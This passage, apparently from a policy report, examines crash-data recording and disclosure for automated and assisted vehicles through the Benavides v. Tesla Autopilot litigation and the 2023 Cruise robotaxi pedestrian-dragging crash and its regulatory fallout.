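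The rules for automated vehicles have smaller gaps. As of February 2026, the group had not agreed on whether the stored data must survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fire after a crash could destroy the only copy in the vehicle. The group also postponed deciding what an EDR should record in an automated car, because the EDR's data would overlap with the DSSAD's. Without a shared clock, investigators may have to match the two files by hand.

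Images make the privacy problem harder than it was for EDRs. Regulation 160 could protect people by leaving out places, dates and names, but a photograph of a street can reveal all three, so the near-miss trigger matters for privacy as well as safety. Under the UN guidance, a driver should be able to see on the car's display that the system switched on or off, but access to the exact times depends on data protection rules. That seems a poor compromise for a driver who needs to prove that the system was on at 08:41.

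The industry is also cautious because detailed records could expose trade secrets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation listed risks to confidential business information alongside risks to privacy. These risks need different remedies. A court can protect trade secrets without depriving the injured person of evidence by letting an expert examine the company's software under a duty of secrecy. Blurring bystanders' faces would meet much of the privacy objection.

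Regulators will see far more of this material than anyone else. ETSC, a European road safety group, complains in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that reports on driver assistance go to national approval authorities and stay closed to independent researchers and the public. Reports under Regulation 185 will also go to authorities, so they could easily end up just as closed. Authorities could answer much of the complaint by publishing the reports without personal details.

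*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. The devices are similar, but control of their data differs. Air accident investigators take charge of a flight recorder after a crash, whereas Regulation 185 allows a manufacturer to keep DSSAD data off the vehicle, presumably on its own servers. The company most likely to be sued would then hold the evidence. A standard interface helps people read the data if they are entitled to it, but that entitlement depends on national law. Some countries have gone further. German law, for example, imposes its own data-retention duties. Elsewhere, a cyclist hit by an automated car may know that 14 seconds of images exist but still have to sue to see them.

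## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data that went missing and was recovered

Even a lawsuit may not produce the crash data. In May 2023, the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* asked the company for its detailed record of a fatal crash in Florida, and Tesla said it had none. In October 2024, their experts recovered a copy from the wrecked car's computer, along with proof that Tesla had received the same file on the night of the crash.

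The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so a human was the driver throughout. The case still matters for automated driving because the manufacturer held the best record of what the software had detected, as it would after a robotaxi crash. Unlike in a driverless robotaxi crash, there was also a driver who could tell the police what he had been doing.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

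George McGee bought a 2019 Model S in early 2019, expecting its driver-assistance package to help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On the evening of 25 April 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that meets another at a T-junction. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

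Autopilot was on, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car kept steering itself. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, 26, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

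McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for watching for stop signs. But he testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither its collision warning nor its automatic emergency brake activated. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, but no reason was recorded. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way down, which is not enough to turn Autopilot off.

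Tesla also had a record of how McGee usually drove. Autopilot monitored his attention by sensing his hands on the steering wheel. If he ignored its warnings, he got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park. He could then shift back into drive and carry on, and he often did. He got 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash.

### Where the snapshot went

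According to the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer normally packs the relevant data into a single file, called a snapshot, after a crash and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by the ID numbers of the Autopilot computer and the trip. Tesla can then produce an augmented video, which overlays the camera footage with the objects the software detected and the path it planned.

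In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report, Thadani and Siddiqui traced the Key Largo snapshot through court records and testimony. The car uploaded the snapshot within moments of the crash, and Tesla's system automatically confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Marking a file this way usually leaves its contents on the chip until new data overwrites them, so the copy was recoverable as long as nobody used the computer much.

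About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician worked on the touchscreen computer and copied some data to a thumb drive, but told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the other computer, which ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. Tesla had to withdraw that testimony after it found evidence that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching the computer on can start a software update, which could overwrite the deleted file.

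The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla gave them video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. At a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any augmented video that existed. In May, Tesla told the court that it had produced everything it had.

In August 2024, the plaintiffs got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol. They had also brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but he objected strongly. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data himself. That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents on his laptop and found the deleted snapshot within minutes. He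 also found the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

The recovery depended heavily on luck, because the police had kept the computers for five years. Insurers normally write off a car this badly damaged and sell it. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), described cases where an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up all over North America. He advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until someone works out what happened.

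### What the snapshot contained

The hacker used the snapshot to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also obtained other log data, which they argued showed that the radar first detected the Tahoe more than 350 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds, 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds and 350 feet in about 3.8 seconds.

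| Distance from impact | Time left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | An attentive driver could see the junction |
| 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | The video shows a detected vehicle |
| 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot switches off |
| 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | The video shows a detected pedestrian |

A car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from 62 mph, and it travels another 136 feet in the second and a half or so that a driver typically takes to react. A warning at 350 feet might therefore have given McGee just enough room to stop. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late for him to stop, although automatic braking at that point could have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. The plaintiffs' complaint about the missing warning therefore depends mostly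 on the radar log, while the video supports their complaint about the missing braking.

Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The first row of the table supports this. Tesla also disputed what the detections meant. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said they came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. If so, the snapshot shows what some of the car's software could recognise, but not necessarily what information reached the software controlling the car. A crash recorder that saved a list of detected objects would raise the same question unless it also logged which part of the system received the list.

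### Honest mistake or concealment

Tesla said it had searched its index for the identity numbers of the Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He also argued that Tesla had no reason to hide evidence so useful to its defence.

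The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the file, steering Riso away from it and trying to erase what was left. They cited the withdrawn testimony, as well as testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's own copy. The manager's account is hard to reconcile with the District Court's finding that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along. Perhaps somebody removed the file from the index but left its contents in storage, though nobody seems to have established this.

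Bloom ruled on the dispute in April 2025, before the trial. The plaintiffs had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or to treat it as settled that the car was defective. She refused both requests because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. But she found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate evidence in its possession, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining the snapshot and the video.

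The judge's ruling was conventional, but it gives companies little incentive to search carefully for crash data. She reasoned that the plaintiffs' case had not been seriously harmed, since by then they had the data and three months to prepare. But they had the data only because they had found it themselves. If the Highway Patrol had scrapped the computers, the harm would have been far greater, yet nobody could have proved that the snapshot ever existed, and Tesla would probably have paid nothing. A company that searches carelessly is penalised only if someone else finds the file, and then mainly by paying for the search. European law instead presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

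### The verdict

Bloom let the claims of design defect and failure to warn go to trial. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, according to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was responsible. Bloom replied that his admission of careless driving didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She allowed the warning claim partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the touchscreen.

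The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective in three ways:

1. Tesla warned in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla could have blocked it there with geofencing, which uses a map to restrict where a feature works.
2. The car checked for hands on the wheel when it should have checked that the driver was watching the road, and its strikeouts were too easy to reset.
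3. The car detected the Tahoe and the pedestrian, but neither warned McGee nor braked.

In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the harm at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's motion lists the amounts in the judgment.

| Claimant | Harm, as the jury valued it | Tesla's 33 per cent |
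|---|---|---|
| One parent | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| The other parent | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The plaintiffs' case was helped by the fact that they were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame. Nelson and Philip Koopman, the engineer who helped devise the "computer driver" proposal, noted that the victims had never agreed to use Autopilot. Tesla's usual defence, that the driver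 knew and accepted the risks, did not apply to them.

Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). That decision probably looked better at the time, because Florida courts seldom allow punitive damages in product cases. Without the punitive award, Tesla would have owed only its share of the compensatory damages, which was less than $60 million. In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported.

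It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Three of the plaintiffs' witnesses testified only about the data. Late in the trial, Bloom ruled that the jury could not consider Tesla's handling of the data when deciding on punitive damages, because it had happened after the crash and had not caused the injuries. But she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla has used her remark to its advantage, although she was not on the jury. Koopman and Nelson, discussing the verdict days later, put more weight on Tesla's marketing and the design of Autopilot.

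If Cummings is right, the verdict gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to preserve their crash data than to improve their driver monitoring.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, two other trade groups and the American Tort Reform Association filed a joint brief supporting Tesla (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

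Tesla's post-trial motion argues that the law did not require it to build a car that no manufacturer was building at the time. Florida juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. In 2019, more than 70 models had driver assistance, but only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing. Tesla considers the Cadillac a different kind of product because it was designed for hands-free driving. Only four cars used a camera to watch the driver. Automatic emergency braking was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Tesla says that extending it to objects beside the road would have caused false alarms and sudden braking in traffic.

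The plaintiffs answer that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution. Economists criticize courts that defer to custom for the same reason. The Cadillac showed that geofencing was possible. Tesla had already decided that Autosteer didn't belong on roads like Card Sound Road, since its own manual warned against using it there. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive limits on its use. Tesla replies that NHTSA reached this view five years after the crash.

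Tesla argues that McGee's driving caused the crash. He was speeding, had his foot on the accelerator, and ran a stop sign where he had stopped dozens of times before. Other drivers have crashed at the same junction without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have been using his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable. Tesla adds that McGee was in control because his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.

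The fact that McGee was holding the wheel helps the plaintiffs more than Tesla, because he was looking at the floor and a system that checks only for hands can't detect that. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that owners used to fool the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. That is also somewhat speculative, but Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts and let McGee keep using Autopilot. McGee's recklessness doesn't rule out a second cause, and the jury evidently believed there were two, since it assigned him twice as much of the blame as Tesla.

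Tesla has a stronger case against the punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its supreme court has compared to the recklessness needed for manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court held in *Tesla v. Banner*, another fatal Autopilot case, that the victim's family could not ask for punitive damages, because Tesla had followed industry standards and warned drivers repeatedly. Federal courts applying Florida law normally have to follow such rulings. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and points out that the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

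Before the trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence, which seemed to be missing in *Banner*, that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have fixed it. Tesla says the family in *Banner* presented much the same evidence. It also argues that some of what the *Benavides* plaintiffs had relied on, including Elon Musk's public statements and the lost data, turned out to be inadmissible for this purpose. The appeals court will have to compare the two sets of evidence, and a ruling for Tesla on this point would not be surprising.

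If the court allows some punitive damages, it will have to decide how much. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". Tesla multiplies the $42.57 million it owes, which gives a limit of $127.71 million. The plaintiffs would instead multiply the full $129 million, which gives $387 million and leaves the $200 million award intact. Tesla's reading seems better, because under the plaintiffs' reading a company that was 1 per cent responsible for $300,000 of harm would owe $3,000 in compensation and could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that when compensatory damages are already large, the Constitution limits punitive damages to the same amount.

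| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| The Constitution limits them to the compensatory sum | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| The court removes them | $0 | $42.57 million |

Leaving aside legal costs, refusing the $60 million offer would have saved Tesla money only in the last case. Tesla also wants the compensatory damages cut because the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

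The court could instead order a new trial. Tesla says it is entitled to one if the evidence for even one of the plaintiffs' theories was too weak, because nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. Tesla also objects to what the jury heard about the data, Musk and other Autopilot crashes. Like the appeals court, a company trying to learn from the verdict cannot tell whether the jury objected to the missing geofence, the driver monitoring, the brakes or the warnings.

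Tesla and its supporters also warn that large awards discourage companies from introducing safety features, since any feature might embolden a few reckless drivers. This over-deterrence argument, which came up earlier, is somewhat convincing for emergency braking, which prevents crashes without requiring the driver to do anything. It is less convincing for a feature that takes over the steering, because that makes it easier for the driver to look away.

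In Florida, Senate Bill 1616, sponsored by State Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. The bill stalled in the judiciary committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek could reintroduce it, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026).

### A crash where the pedal settled more

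The same kind of data can also favour Tesla. In Texas in 2026, a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than a fifth of the way, and Autopilot was steering until just before the crash. In Texas the driver was demanding full power, so it would be much harder to blame the software for that car's speed. The pedal reading shows whether the driver or Autopilot was controlling the speed, but not why the driver pressed the accelerator. People sometimes press it when they mean to brake, and a lawyer could still ask whether a car should accept full power when it is heading for a house.

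In Key Largo, an EDR alone would have shown a car at 62 mph with its accelerator pressed and no braking, which also suggests the driver was at fault. The case against Tesla depended on the snapshot and the strikeout records, and no recorder rule required the company to keep either.

### What changed afterwards

Since the verdict, Tesla has discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and in February 2026 it agreed to drop the name in California. The more direct cause of these changes was a different case, in which a California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name misled customers. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of sales in the state unless it gave the name up. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, links the changes to the company's growing legal exposure.

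There is no public evidence that the verdict led Tesla to change the features the Florida jury heard about, whether by introducing geofencing, lengthening the lockout after a strikeout or extending emergency braking. Even if Tesla had made such changes, other factors could have caused them. Federal investigations and recalls had been pushing it in the same direction for years, and driver-monitoring technology was improving. Separating the verdict's effect from these would require internal documents or a comparison with a similar manufacturer that had not lost a case. Tesla also has a reason to wait, since the appeal could still eliminate most of what it owes.

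The clearest change is in how Tesla handles lawsuits. Electrek reported that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot cases in the months after the verdict. Settlements get money to families sooner but usually keep the evidence private, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. Much of what the public knows about Tesla's snapshots came out because the *Benavides* plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement and went to trial.

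The data may even have become harder to get. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been tightening its controls, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tesla may have good security reasons for the change, which may have nothing to do with the verdict. But if he is right, these plaintiffs could not have recovered their evidence the same way under the tighter controls. They would have had to rely on Tesla's own search, which had failed for more than a year.

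Disputes over Tesla's records have continued in other cases, though not all of them concern crash data. Electrek reported that a judge in another wrongful death suit found that Tesla had failed to produce thousands of pages of incident reports it possessed, then delivered about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a Florida family who asked a court to rule against Tesla because, they said, it had repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

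Even NHTSA has had to wait for Tesla to convert crash data and video into a readable format. In correspondence the agency published, Tesla gave this as one reason for requesting an extension to 9 March 2026, which NHTSA granted. A federal agency can set a deadline and demand the next batch if the first is incomplete, but an injured person has to know what to ask for. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could not prove that their file existed until they had found it.

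## The 2023 Cruise crash: good records, incomplete disclosure

The *Benavides* plaintiffs spent more than a year looking for a file that Tesla said it did not have. By contrast, Cruise had the full video within five hours after one of its robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, yet several regulators who met with Cruise that day left without knowing about it.

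Cruise, which General Motors (GM) largely owned, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) published both reports after blacking out parts of Exponent's. They are the most detailed public account of the crash, but the company under investigation paid for them. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

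### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver then fled. Exponent timed each event from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

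| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
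| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | It pulls forward with her underneath |
| 5.8 | – | A wheel-speed fault triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi pulled forward because its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors, so the software calculated her position incorrectly. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not classify that lane as a place to stop.

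The software never identified the person under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have kept driving for up to 100 feet, or a whole block, before pulling over.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that it might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would seem to have had time. Cruise's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman but did not account for what would happen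 if they collided. Philip Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

A human driver would have had much less chance of avoiding the first impact. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which in total is more than the 2.9 seconds available. It also found that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Under the "computer driver" rule that Koopman helped devise, Cruise would therefore probably be liable for the dragging but not for the first impact, and doctors would have to try to work out which injuries each caused.

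### The records and who had seen them

An ordinary event data recorder would probably have saved nothing, because even at its peak deceleration of 1.17 g, the robotaxi was not slowing quickly enough to reach the 8 km/h change in speed that triggers recording. A logger that followed SAE's recommendation to record for up to 250 milliseconds after an event would have stopped recording more than a second and a half before the robotaxi began dragging the pedestrian. The images that UN Regulation 185 requires would have covered about five of the seven seconds of dragging.

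Cruise's own records showed much more. The car saved its speed, wheel data and the software's tracking of objects, along with a 45-second video from nine cameras that shows both the impact and the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood that marked how far the car had moved. Remote assistance staff in Arizona received data from the car within seconds. According to notes of a later interview, one of them said "you could see and hear the bumps".

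This information was slow to reach the people in charge. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, after it had uploaded everything else from the car. Nobody interviewed the remote assistance contractors until the following week. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), also by Koopman, contrasts these contractors, who seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, with the crisis team, which had to work it out for itself.

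Cruise employees knew the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company briefed any regulator. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked it out from the remote assistance data and posted a message at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

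### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives had video disproving this and spent the night trying to correct it. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, chose camera angles for a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Cruise didn't use that clip, but it showed reporters a 21-second one that ended around when the robotaxi hit her, and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" afterward. The staff who drafted that sentence shortly after midnight did not know it was misleading. At dawn, senior leaders learned that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. They decided not to amend the public statement, and the press team kept giving reporters the same line into the afternoon.

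| Audience | What Cruise first gave them on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A clip without the dragging, and the "complete stop" statement | A city politician told Forbes, which reported it on 6 October |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the footage failed | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video call; the two sides dispute what it showed | Another government agency told it |
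| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played without interruption | They saw it in the meeting |

Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings with officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. On the NHTSA call, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. He paused it after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Notes from the preparatory meeting show that a deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it on the call.

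An hour later, Cruise briefed the DMV. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer could not settle the question. The city officials' meeting that afternoon offers some indirect evidence. When the video played properly, the officials noticed the car start moving again and asked about it. Two Cruise employees watching it for the first time also noticed at once. None of the DMV's staff asked about it, which would be surprising if they had seen the whole video clearly.

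The DMV requested the footage on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed it a different video, which lacked footage from the lower front cameras that gave the clearest view. Cruise uploaded the full version only after officials objected. The CPUC's case depended on whether a Cruise employee had offered to show the video during a phone call. He said he had, but the analyst he spoke to swore that he had not. In its written answers of 19 October, Cruise described the car pulling over but did not mention that a woman was under it.

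The clearest omission was in Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, whose standing order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. The deputy general counsel from the preparatory meeting was one of the two people who had to approve it. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It did not describe the dragging until a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

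### Mistake or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best evidence against intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of 3 October and showed it to the city officials two hours later. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV is unlikely to have shared the video with other agencies that might pass it on.

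But that evidence mainly counts against a plan made in advance, and people can mislead a regulator without a plan if each waits for somebody else to raise an awkward fact. The evidence does much less to explain why Cruise said nothing once it knew the video had failed. Two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The press team also kept using a statement that its senior members knew was incomplete.

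In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding but does not quite contradict it, because a company can intend to influence an investigation without planning to deceive. Cruise also made the admission in a deal to avoid prosecution, so no court tested the evidence.

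Dan Luu, who has published a detailed summary of the report, offers a less sinister explanation. He argues that the conduct the report condemns is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. His explanation fits the evidence quite well, but it isn't reassuring, because it suggests that other companies moving from software into transport would behave the same way. Cruise later reviewed its other crash reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

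### The fines and the lost business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour after the impact and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled all 950 of its cars. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut 24 per cent of its staff, as described in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

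| Date | Consequence | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends driverless permits | – |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files the recall of 950 cars | – |
| By June 2024 | Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC settlement | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |
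| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | More than $10 billion already spent |

SFist (2024) reported the $8 million settlement. The police had found the Nissan's driver most at fault, but the driver had fled, so Cruise was the obvious party to pay. SFist also reported that the CPUC turned down a request from the city's transport agency for an independent investigation and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report instead.

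Cruise first offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld the full details. Cruise agreed to pay that amount. The daily maximum works out to about $7.90 for each of Cruise's 950 cars.

The two federal agreements also imposed continuing duties. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. The deferred prosecution agreement lets prosecutors revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. These duties soon had little practical effect because Cruise ceased operations. NHTSA later closed its investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians because of the shutdown and the recall.

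The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02 per cent of what GM had spent on Cruise. Federal authorities can impose far larger ones. In 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million after failing to disclose a defect to NHTSA and the public, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. That defect had killed people across the country, so a much larger sum was appropriate, but $900 million is more than 400 times what Cruise paid.

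Another company would have much more reason to fear a suspension than these fines. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting its car had dragged a pedestrian would bring a one-month suspension costing $50 million. If the only penalty for hiding the dragging were a $2.1 million fine, hiding it would be cheaper even if the company were certain to be caught. If getting caught would destroy a business worth $1 billion, hiding it would save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 5 per cent.

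That deterrent works only if regulators treat honest companies better. The DMV's first reason for the suspension was the car's behaviour, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had promptly disclosed everything. A company that expects to lose its permit either way has little to gain by volunteering the worst facts. Cruise was also likely to be found out, because the crash happened on a busy downtown street and firefighters had to lift the car off the woman. After a crash on an empty road, a company might reasonably expect a much lower chance of discovery.

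The crash and what Cruise left out explain at most part of the commercial loss. GM said it left because of the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, and Cruise had been expensive to run long before October 2023. But the suspension took away Cruise's main market while rivals kept operating, which probably weakened its case for more money. The executives who lost their jobs may be a more useful warning, since the people who decide what to tell a regulator are thinking about their own careers as well as the company's value.

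### Two failures with different remedies

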